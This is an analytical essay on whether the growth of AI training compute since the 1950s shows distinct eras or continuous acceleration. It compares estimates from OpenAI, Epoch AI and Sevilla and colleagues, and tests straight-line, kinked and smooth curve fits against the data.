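# Discrete eras or continuous acceleration in the growth of AI training compute since the 1950s

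## What is being measured, and what would count as an era?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in the final training run of an AI model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a set of examples. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The count excludes abandoned attempts before the final run and the computation used to run the model for users afterwards.

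The record starts in 1950 with Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built from relay circuits and that learned its way through a maze with 40 walls (Our World in Data, *Scaling up*, 2025). Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training. That is the highest figure in a list of models from May 2010 to September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of training compute. Our World in Data puts the doubling time of training compute at roughly two years from 1950 to 2010 and roughly six months since.

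OpenAI drew attention to this series in 2018 with an analysis called *AI and Compute*. It argued that AI progress depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that compute is by far the easiest of these to measure. OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought the per-model number was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

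### Two ways to estimate it

Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, researchers have to reconstruct it, and they have two main methods.

One is to count the operations. In a forward pass the model processes one example and produces an output. In the backward pass that follows, the training program works out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, so a full pass costs three times the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula:

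training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

An epoch here is one run through the whole training set. For language models built on the transformer, the standard design since 2017, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The formula then simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs.

The other method starts from the hardware:

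training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the advertised peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because few workloads divide evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch AI prefers counting when both methods are possible, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

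OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that University of Toronto researchers published in 2012, and reported the results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.

- Counting: 1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image × 2 operations per multiply-add × 3 for the full pass. OpenAI gives the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.
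- Hardware: 2 chips × 5.5 days × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 0.33 utilisation. OpenAI gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

(The printed inputs to the count multiply to 0.0056, presumably because OpenAI rounded them.) The two results differ by 7%, which is closer than one should generally expect. For a Google project that trained 12,800 networks in search of a good design, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting and 31 from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Records* shows both calculations for the more recent Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Its 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation give 7.7 × 10²³.

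### How far off the estimates are

OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two to three for models after 2012. When it later extended the series back to 1959, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because old computers varied widely in design and many old papers give few details about the machine.

Epoch AI grades each compute estimate in its database, and each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Speculative grades are common where secrecy is greatest, so estimates for recent models are not necessarily more precise. OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 is graded Speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Where a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes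 estimates compute from test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score.

The definition of training can matter more than any of this. In its headline comparison, OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017, at 300,000 times the training compute of AlexNet, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's later list of notable models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, more than two hundred times less. The gap is larger than any error band that either organisation states. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of the system's training compute went into simulating games, so the two figures may differ because only one includes the simulation.

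Epoch AI counts integer operations for older models that used them. It doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. Because chips perform 16-bit operations faster, part of the recent growth comes from the use of less precise arithmetic, though this accounts for a small share of a rise of many factors of ten.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

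A graph with a linear vertical axis would make most of this record unreadable. If the point for Grok 4 were a metre above the horizontal axis, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be 0.6 millimetres above it, and AlexNet about a nanometre. Such a graph would also mislead readers about timing. Anything that grows by a constant percentage looks flat for a long while and then appears to take off, even though its growth rate hasn't changed, and the apparent take-off moves whenever someone extends the time axis by a few years.

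On a logarithmic scale, each equal step upward stands for the same multiplication. Suppose that compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year. Then after t years

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g,

which is a straight line. Its slope, log₁₀ g, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. A constant growth rate gives a straight line however fast the growth is, and an era, in the sense that matters here, is a period that one such line describes.

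A change of era then appears as a bend in the line, a jump, or both at once. The line bends if the growth rate switches at some date. It jumps and continues at its old slope if developers suddenly start to train models a hundred times larger and then keep growing them at the old rate. Under smooth acceleration, the growth rate rises gradually year after year, so the points follow a curve that steepens throughout and no date stands out as a boundary.

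An abrupt change in growth rate is hard to distinguish from a gradual one in real data. For example, compute might grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2010 and by 0.6 afterwards, or its growth rate might climb evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 between 2005 and 2015. The two curves coincide outside that decade. Within it they are never more than half an order of magnitude apart, a factor of about three, which is the error band of a single good estimate. Such errors can average out over many data points, but not over a handful.

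Sources quote growth in three forms, and one example is enough to convert between them. The headline rate from Epoch AI for notable models since 2010 is 4.4x a year. The logarithm of 4.4 is 0.64, so this is 0.64 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, and 0.30 divided by 0.64 is 0.47 years, a doubling time of 5.6 months. (The results table under the same headline gives 4.7x, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The headline figure lies inside the interval, and the difference is too small to affect the argument about eras.)

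*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which gave the eras their names, found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010. That is growth of about 1.5x, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, a year.

We can use these rates to express estimation errors as time. A threefold error in the estimate for a 2020s model shifts it about nine months earlier or later on the trend. A tenfold error for a 1980s model equals almost six years of growth at that period's slower rate. Independent errors mostly add scatter, but estimates that are consistently too high or too low for a whole stretch of years can change a trend's slope or the date when growth appears to speed up or slow down. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased when it fits its own trend line.

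### Which models go into the record

Nearly all the work on this question uses Epoch AI's database, which began as the dataset for the paper by Sevilla and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, the database held 3,731 models by late 2026, of which 1,429 had an estimate of training compute and 1,128 counted as notable.

A notable model has to meet at least one criterion. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists them:

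- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised test
- historical importance of a similar order

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model at their discretion. The citation threshold used to be 1,000, so analyses from different years cover slightly different sets of models. A model must also have actually been trained, so the database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, but excludes a purely theoretical work on the same kind of system.

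Notable models need not be large. Epoch AI's list of notable models for December 2014 includes a Google language model trained with 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a small image model trained with 6.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, almost half a million times less. A trend line through all notable models therefore shows the middle of a very wide range. Errors in estimating training compute are small compared with that range.

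Frontier models are the top edge of the cloud. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines them as models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, though other definitions are in use. The threshold rises as models grow, so a model at the frontier in 2015 would be far below it ten years later. For 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1x a year among notable models and 5.3x a year among frontier models, a difference that compounds to a factor of about forty over fourteen years. A new group of very large models could also make the frontier bend or jump while the middle of the cloud continued as before.

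The length of the record matters as much as the choice of models, because the data from before 2010 are thin. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after it, and Epoch AI took the early ones mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Even fewer early models have a compute estimate. Sevilla and colleagues had estimates for 19 models from 1952 to 2009. These early models are almost certainly the ones that later writers thought worth remembering, and they may not have been the ones that used the most compute.

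The full record and the record since 2010 are suited to separate questions. For the full record, the question is whether growth sped up at all over seventy years, and whether it did so at a particular time or gradually. The change in growth rate is large enough to be visible even in poor data, but its timing is harder to determine. The record since 2010 is far denser, but it starts after or during that change. The question there is whether the growth rate has changed again, and the answer can differ between notable models and the frontier.

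An answer for one record doesn't settle the question for the other. A sharp bend around 2010 could be followed by a straight line or by more bends. A smooth curve through all seventy years does imply that growth should still have been accelerating after 2010. The shape of the curve determines how much acceleration to expect in only fifteen years, and whether it would be visible among models whose training compute differs by factors of thousands.

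Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of AI training compute into eras but allowed for other readings. Two years later, Epoch AI raised the possibility that growth had been accelerating smoothly over the long run. The dispute is over whether growth really went through distinct eras or whether the eras result from how researchers fit lines to the data.

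## How were the eras drawn?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers placed boundaries in the record of training compute at 2010, 2012, 2014, late 2015, 2016 and 2018. Some of these boundaries mark a change in the slope of a fitted line. Others mark a change in hardware, or a place where a researcher thought the points on a graph fell into groups.

### OpenAI's four periods, then two

The earliest of these divisions appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which graphs 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the graph roughly tracks the largest models. OpenAI drew a single straight line through the points, with a doubling time of 3.4 months.

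In the same graph, OpenAI said it could "roughly see" four eras:

- Before 2012, researchers rarely trained models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once.
- From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs, and training compute ranged from about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and reached 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. Each chip trained on its own share of the examples, and adding still more chips brought less and less benefit.
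- In 2016 and 2017, developers raised that limit with specialised chips, faster connections between chips, and training methods that divide more easily among many machines.

These periods describe how developers trained their models, not changes in how fast compute grew. The range for 2014–2016 is a hundred times higher than the range for 2012–2014, or 10x a year, and OpenAI gave roughly the same rate for the whole series, so the growth rate did not change at the 2014 boundary. If an era is a period with one constant growth rate, everything on the graph belonged to the same era. The graph had no data points from before 2012.

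OpenAI filled that gap in November 2019 by extending the series back to 1959 with about ten older systems. The oldest was the perceptron, an early machine that learned to sort inputs into classes. This time OpenAI based the division on growth rates, with training compute doubling about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The older rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

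OpenAI also looked for the booms and busts that usually feature in histories of AI, and found little sign of them. The series covers only training compute, so it leaves out expert systems, which attracted much of the investment in those decades. OpenAI thought the slow growth before 2012 probably came from limits on how much compute those projects could use and from limited willingness to pay for larger experiments. But it said the data alone couldn't support a strong conclusion.

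The two slopes differ so much that errors in the older estimates could hardly explain the difference. The date of the boundary is less certain. The original series began with AlexNet in 2012, so OpenAI's boundary fell exactly where the new data met the old. OpenAI did not report whether 2008 or 2010 would have fitted better, and ten points spread over half a century were too few to settle it.

### A stall after 2018?

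Lyzhov (2021) argued in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the 3.4-month trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov added compute estimates for the largest recent projects to OpenAI's graph. The compute of the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. To return to OpenAI's trend line, a developer would have needed about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

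Lyzhov compared the highest points at two dates rather than fitting a new line, so the argument depends heavily on a few estimates. One was Lyzhov's estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. A reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴, about eight times GPT-3's compute, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov replied that the earlier calculation was probably based on a misreading of DeepMind's description of how many copies of the system trained at once. Another reader then said that Lyzhov had confused chips with circuit boards and that the right figure was 6 × 10²², one-fortieth of the highest estimate.

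Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, took the more usual approach of fitting lines to a larger set of 57 models from 1957 to 2021, which included all of OpenAI's, and kept the boundary at 2012. Over OpenAI's window, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the doubling time was 3.6 months, almost the same as OpenAI's figure. From 2012 to mid-2021, it was 6.2 months. OpenAI's slope was therefore a fair description of its period, but adding about three and a half years of data nearly doubled the doubling time, even though the boundary stayed at 2012. Heim declined to interpret the trends because the dataset was incomplete and the selection of models ambiguous.

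In January 2022, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) also made an economic argument against the fast trend. It concluded that developers could not sustain OpenAI's growth rate for long, given training costs, hardware supply and engineering difficulties, and suggested that a slowdown might already have begun.

### Three eras from 123 models

Sevilla and colleagues, including Heim, more than doubled the dataset again, to 123 models from 1952 to 2022. They called these milestone models and chose them using an early version of the criteria that now define notable models. For models from 2020 onwards, they relied on their own judgement because these had had little time to collect citations. Unlike OpenAI's dataset, theirs did not require models to be large.

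The researchers removed a few models that had used very little compute for their time, many of them from unusual fields such as poker. By default, they kept unusually large models, because these interested them most. They then chose periods and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each one.

To see how uncertain the slopes were, they used a bootstrap: they refitted each line to 1,000 random resamples of the data and recorded how much the slope varied. In each resample they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates. That allowance is generous enough for a well-documented recent model and probably too small for a model from the 1960s. These are their main results:

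| Trend | Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep Learning (regular-scale models) | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-Scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Some numbers differ slightly between parts of the paper. The abstract gives the doubling time before 2010 as roughly 20 months, the results give 21.3, and the conclusion gives 18. All three lie inside the interval, as does the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, so the differences don't affect the argument. The number of large-scale models is 16, 19 or 20, depending on the table.

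Sevilla and colleagues found that the trend in training compute steepened around 2010, with no jump. The intervals for the two slopes are far apart, which is strong evidence that compute grew much faster after about 2010 than before. Growth after 2010 was also similar across the larger fields, with compute doubling every 6.0 months among 25 vision models and every 4.8 months among 36 language models, but there was no consistent trend among 13 game-playing systems.

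According to the paper, large companies began in late 2015 to train a few models with far more compute than the existing trend would have predicted, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first major Go-playing program. Compute for other models kept growing at about the same rate, doubling every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016 and every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022. "Era" is therefore a slightly odd word for the Large-Scale Era, which ran alongside the Deep Learning Era, whereas the Deep Learning Era had replaced what came before it.

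The two growth rates also could not both have lasted without the "large-scale" models eventually becoming the smaller ones. Regular-scale models, doubling every 5.7 months, would gain about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year on large-scale models, doubling every 9.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues put the initial gap at two to three orders of magnitude in their conclusion, so it would close in seven to eleven years. They warned that the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise, since they had so few of them. In case it was real, they suggested explanations such as the chip shortage of 2020–2022, limited budgets, and large models that companies had trained without publishing the details.

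### Why 2010 and not 2012

Histories of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, often begin in September 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. OpenAI and Heim had both used that year, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 for reasons based on the history of the technology.

AlexNet was a large network trained on GPUs, and it beat the traditional methods, but earlier systems had some or all of these features. Researchers had pointed out the value of GPUs for large machine-learning models in 2005, and by 2006 others were training image networks on them. Networks of comparable size had existed since the early 2000s. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with eight in AlexNet, and greatly improved on the best results in recognising handwritten digits. Participants at a 2009 workshop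 proposed deep networks as the way forward for speech research, and by early 2012 this had become the dominant view in the field.

Sevilla and colleagues did not calculate the era boundaries from the compute data. They called the start of the deep learning era a matter for reasonable debate and tested the effect of moving it. Moving it to 2012 shortens the earlier doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months and lengthens the later one, for all models together, from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

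Moving the boundary hardly changes the slopes because it transfers only seven models, those from 2010 and 2011, from one line to the other, and these points lie close to where the lines meet. If two lines cross in 2010 and follow the paper's slopes, they are only about one order of magnitude apart in 2012, and notable models from a single year can differ by much more.

This makes the two growth rates more believable, because they don't depend on an exact starting date. But it doesn't show that there was one, because the slopes on either side would have been about as stable if growth had sped up gradually between, say, 2007 and 2013.

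### Picking the large-scale models

The boundary in late 2015 depends on which models count as large-scale, and Sevilla and colleagues were open about how they decided. They looked at the graph and marked the models that seemed to belong to a separate trend. Afterwards they looked for a rule that would select roughly the same models. The rule compares each model with others published within two years of it:

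Z = (log of the model's compute − mean log compute of its neighbours) ÷ standard deviation of the neighbours' log compute

A model counts as large-scale if Z is at least 0.76. That value was chosen because it reproduced a selection already made by eye.

Such a rule can't serve as independent evidence that the group exists. If the logarithms of training compute formed a single bell curve, with no separate group of very large models, about 22% of models would still have a Z above 0.76. The paper classifies 19 of the 79 models in its data for 2016 to 2022 as large-scale, which is 24%.

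Even the distance between the two trends could come from the cut. If we split a bell curve at 0.76 standard deviations above its mean, the average of the upper group is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the lower one. The paper doesn't state the standard deviation, but we can estimate it roughly. The line through all models from 2016 to 2022 rises by 3.7 orders of magnitude and accounts for a third of the variance. If publication dates are evenly spread, the standard deviation about the line is then around 1.5 orders of magnitude. That would make the gap about 2.6 orders of magnitude, which is within the two to three reported in the paper's conclusion. The abstract gives a smaller gap, of 10 to 100 times. A single population could therefore produce both the size of the large-scale group and its distance from the rest, though this doesn't prove that the large-scale models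 were just the top of one population.

Sevilla and colleagues describe applying the cut-off only to models after 2016, so a 2012 model that stood just as far above its contemporaries could not be placed in a comparable group.

The graph doesn't seem to show a clear gap between large-scale and regular-scale models, though such a gap would resolve much of this. Sevilla and colleagues list 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Google's language model Switch, and they count only about 20 large-scale models in total. They tried lower cut-offs and found that the slopes changed little, but any such cut-off will produce an upper trend and a lower one.

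The paper's better evidence for a jump comes from record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier model in the dataset, because identifying them doesn't require a cut-off. The fitted line for records from 2009 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the next one starts at 4 × 10²¹, more than a thousand times higher. But each line has only seven models, and the paper cautions against fitting trends to records because a few outliers can dominate them. The dataset also has about 20 models from 2010 to 2016 and 79 from the next six years. A larger sample tends to contain more extreme cases, so the records would have risen somewhat even if developers had not changed how they worked.

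### Why the authors kept the division

Sevilla and colleagues described the three eras as a tentative framing, said that other interpretations were possible, and ended the paper by saying they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models. In a summary published alongside the paper, they called the eras "one of the more speculative contributions" of their work and asked how anyone could be sure that the large-scale trend wasn't noise.

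Sevilla and colleagues kept it mainly because it seemed to explain why earlier studies disagreed. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months and Lyzhov one of more than two years, over adjacent periods. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models in OpenAI's window, so OpenAI's result was not due to its choice of 15 systems. They saw two possible explanations for the slower growth that Lyzhov found afterwards. Either a single trend was very fast until the end of 2017 and then slowed down, or a few companies had started a separate trend in late 2015 and OpenAI had fitted one line to a mixture of both trends.

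*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* favoured a separate trend for large-scale models for two reasons. First, it seemed to fit the years after 2017 better. Regular-scale models doubled their compute every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, so there was no slowdown among them to explain. Second, the paper described spending on the largest models as a drastic departure from earlier practice, citing outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. It treated these costs as rough and acknowledged that, without inside knowledge, it was unclear whether such projects were a separate category or the continuation of a trend.

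The fit after 2017 is less convincing when the large-scale models are compared in the same way. Their compute doubled every 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards, and the 95% intervals for the two rates don't overlap. The growth rate should not change that much within a single era. However, the early rate is estimated from only seven models, several of them versions of AlphaGo, so it may reflect one DeepMind project more than the industry.

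Fitting lines to short periods can also mislead. With data this scattered, cutting the record in two can make both halves look steeper than the whole. For all models together, the doubling time is 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and 4.5 months after it, but 5.7 months over the whole period. This is possible because each line was free to start at its own level. The earlier line ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, though nobody thinks training compute fell that much in December 2017.

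The 2010 boundary has lasted better than the one in late 2015. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) still starts its trends in 2010. It repeats that the authors chose the 0.76 cut-off to match their intuition, and replaces that rule with the simpler top-ten definition of frontier models. This definition applies in the same way to every year since 2010, so it doesn't build a new class of models into the data from 2015 onwards.

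## Could one smooth curve describe all seventy years?

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the periods before and after 2010, but never a single curve across both. Their fits therefore don't show whether the growth rate changed abruptly at some date or had been rising all along.

A single straight line does not fit all seventy years. The line through the models from 1952 to 2009 reaches 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010. At the same slope it would reach about 2 × 10¹⁶ by early 2022, but the line through the later models reaches 6 × 10²², nearly three million times as much. The slope must have increased, but it could have done so at one date or a little every year.

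### Six candidates

L(t) is the base-10 logarithm of training compute in year t, so its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. In the table, τ is the date of a breakpoint, T is the date when a hyperbola reaches infinity, and the other letters are constants.

| Model | L(t) | Growth rate | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | b | 2 |
| Kinked line | a + bt before τ, a + bτ + c(t − τ) after | b before τ, c after | 4 |
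| Discontinuous line | a + bt before τ, d + c(t − τ) after | b before τ, c after | 5 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct | 3 |
| Exponentially rising rate | a + b × e^(kt) | bk × e^(kt) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a − n × log₁₀(T − t) | n ÷ (2.303 × (T − t)) | 3 |

The last column counts only the parameters that define the trend. A full statistical model also needs at least one parameter for the scatter of the data around the trend.

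Kinked and discontinuous exponentials appear as kinked and discontinuous lines on a logarithmic scale. They need more parameters than the smooth curves, and each additional era adds at least a new slope and a start date. The start date makes the fit particularly flexible, since whoever fits the line can put the break wherever it most improves the fit.

In the quadratic, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, so if we go back far enough, the rate is negative and the curve has training compute shrinking. An exponentially rising rate increases by the same percentage every year, so it is always positive and never becomes infinite, although growth soon becomes very fast.

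The hyperbola is easier to understand in FLOP than in logarithms:

C(t) = A ÷ (T − t)ⁿ

The hyperbola's doubling time at time t is 0.693 × (T − t) ÷ n. This falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at T, when compute would be infinite. Infinite compute is impossible, so the hyperbola must stop fitting the record before T, but it could still describe the preceding decades.

In an intermediate case, the growth rate might climb over some years from one constant value to another, which gives a kinked line with a rounded corner. This curve needs five parameters, including one for the width of the corner, and becomes an ordinary kinked line if the width is zero. Many disagreements about eras are about how wide the corner is.

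### An illustration

This example illustrates the differences but is not a fit to the data. Suppose training compute doubled every 21.3 months in 1981 and every 5.6 months in 2016. Sevilla and colleagues found these doubling times for all models before and after 2010, and the two years are the midpoints of those periods. Each smooth curve has three free parameters, so these two conditions fix its growth rate at every date and leave only its height undetermined.

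The hyperbola's doubling time falls by 15.7 months over 35 years, or 0.45 months a year. At this rate, it falls from 5.6 months in 2016 to zero about twelve and a half years later, so the curve reaches infinity in mid-2028.

Under the quadratic, the growth rate rises by 0.0136 each year, from 0.170 to 0.645 orders of magnitude a year. If we extend this back from 1981, growth reaches zero in mid-1968, and the quadratic implies that training compute was falling before then. That is clearly wrong for the 1950s and 1960s.

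For the exponentially rising rate, the growth rate itself goes up by 3.9% a year and doubles about every 18 years.

The table compares these curves with a kinked line that switches between the same two doubling times at the start of 2010. The last column gives the total rise in orders of magnitude.

| Model | Growth a year, 1960 | 2000 | Spring 2023 | Total rise, 1981–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
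| Kinked line | 1.5x | 1.5x | 4.4x | 8.8 |
| Quadratic | 0.8x | 2.7x | 5.5x | 14.3 |
| Exponentially rising rate | 1.2x | 2.2x | 7.1x | 12.5 |
| Hyperbola | 1.3x | 1.9x | 35x | 10.8 |

We can check the figures for spring 2023 against later data. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, a window centered on spring 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval rules out the hyperbola but neither of the other two smooth curves. The kinked line matches the 4.4x estimate exactly, but this is weak evidence for it because almost any plausible growth rate would have fallen inside the interval. The interval is so wide because the window covers only 27 months of widely scattered models.

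A hyperbola can nearly be reconciled with the estimates. The doubling time for 1981 is uncertain, and shortening it by five months, to 16.4 months, moves the date of infinity by almost six years, to 2034, and lowers growth in spring 2023 to 11.8x a year. That growth rate is at the very top of Epoch AI's interval, but the 16.4-month doubling time is just outside the 95% interval that Sevilla and colleagues give in their main results for the early period, which starts at 17.0 months. Because the date of infinity is so sensitive to this one input, such dates are of little use as forecasts.

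The total rise from 1981 to 2016 is a stricter check on the smooth curves. According to the fitted lines, training compute grew from about 2.4 × 10⁹ FLOP to about 8 × 10¹⁸, a rise of 9.5 orders of magnitude, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.8 either way because of scatter among the models. The hyperbola overshoots this rise by more than one order of magnitude, the curve with an exponentially rising rate by three, and the quadratic by nearly five.

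They overshoot because they speed up too early. A rise of 9.5 orders of magnitude in 35 years averages 0.27 a year, much closer to the early rate of 0.17 than to the later 0.65. Growth must have stayed slow for most of that time and sped up late.

The smooth curves bend more sharply if we drop the 1981 doubling time and instead require a rise of 9.5 orders of magnitude. The quadratic then implies that compute fell until late 1985, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in 2025, which has already passed. The exponentially rising rate fits better. It implies an average doubling time of about 28 months from 1952 to 2010 and growth of 9.8x a year in spring 2023, both within the measured intervals but close to their edges. So at least one smooth curve passes these checks, but most of its acceleration has to come near the end of the record.

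If the growth rate was constant at first and constant again later at a higher level, the same arithmetic gives a date of around mid-2008 for the change, give or take a few years. We can't use it to work out how long the change took, because a sudden switch in mid-2008 would produce the same total rise in compute as a steady climb in the growth rate from 2003 to 2014.

### Nineteen models in 58 years

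The most direct way to distinguish the two descriptions would be to compare growth rates within the years before 2010. If growth was accelerating smoothly, it should have been faster in the 1990s than in the 1960s, whereas a single early era implies the same rate in both decades. Sevilla and colleagues had 19 models for this whole period, about one every three years.

Their straight line accounts for 77% of the variation in log compute among these models (R² = 0.77). That does not show that the trend is straight, because training compute rose by almost ten orders of magnitude over the period, and a straight line will account for most of the variation in nearly anything that rises that much, including a gentle curve.

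We can roughly estimate how much curvature could go undetected in the data. If the models are evenly spread over the period, an R² of 0.77 implies that they typically lie about 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 40, above or below the line. With that much scatter, the usual formula for the error of a slope gives a 95% interval of about 17 to 30 months for the doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues got 17.0 to 29.3 months from their bootstrap, so the estimate of the scatter is reasonable.

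If we split the period at 1981 and fit a line to each half, each line has only nine or ten models and covers 29 years instead of 58, so its slope is far less certain. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two slopes is about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, which is larger than the average growth rate for the whole period. Training compute could have doubled every 45 months before 1981 and every 14 months from 1981 to 2010, and the difference would still not be statistically significant.

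The hyperbola in the illustration would be hard to detect by this standard. Its average growth rate is 0.13 before 1981 and 0.26 from 1981 to 2010, a difference of 0.13. The exponentially rising rate gives a difference of 0.21, which is about the limit of what the models could reveal. Only the quadratic, with a difference of 0.39, would probably stand out. All three curves imply an average doubling time of 17 to 22 months over the full 58 years, within the measured interval. A straight-line fit with a doubling time of 21.3 months is therefore not evidence that the doubling time was constant.

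Dividing the early data differently doesn't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or broke in 2010. Moving the boundary to 2012 shortens the early doubling time slightly. Smooth acceleration would produce this change, but so would a break in 2010, because the later boundary would put a few faster-growing models in the early group. The change is also well within the margin of error. Record-setting models are a cleaner group, but only ten of them predate 2010, and their doubling time of 19.9 months has a wide interval of 14.4 to 30.4 months.

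The choice of early models could also change the shape of the curve. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to lengthen the early doubling time slightly, because little-cited papers are easier to find from recent decades than from the 1950s and 1960s. The added models would mostly be small and fairly recent, so they would lower the later end of the early trend line and make growth before 2010 appear to accelerate less.

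More data would help, but quadrupling the number of models would only halve the margin of error. With the same scatter and even spacing over time, we would need about 70 models from before 2010 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one the hyperbola implies.

### Longer records of computing power

Researchers have also asked whether one smooth curve describes the growth of computing hardware, which has a longer and better-documented history than AI training. Their answers don't apply directly to training compute, which depends on how much developers spend and how long they train as well as on the speed of the machines. But the hardware studies show to what extent a fuller record can settle the question.

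*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found a break in the growth of computing productivity in the 1940s, as electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. The study covers 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to personal computers, as well as calculation by hand. Nordhaus measured how quickly each could complete standard tasks and what the computation cost. Before the 1940s, productivity rose by around 3% a year, roughly in line with the rest of the economy, so it took more than two decades to double. From 1945 it doubled about every 18 months on average.

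Nordhaus dated the break with a Chow test, which checks whether a trend's coefficients differ before and after a given year. The most likely year was 1944, but the test couldn't reliably distinguish it from neighboring years. The growth rate rose fifteenfold at this break, whereas the growth rate of training compute rose less than fourfold around 2010. The data from before 1945 are poor. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates of the speed of early machines differed by as much as a factor of three.

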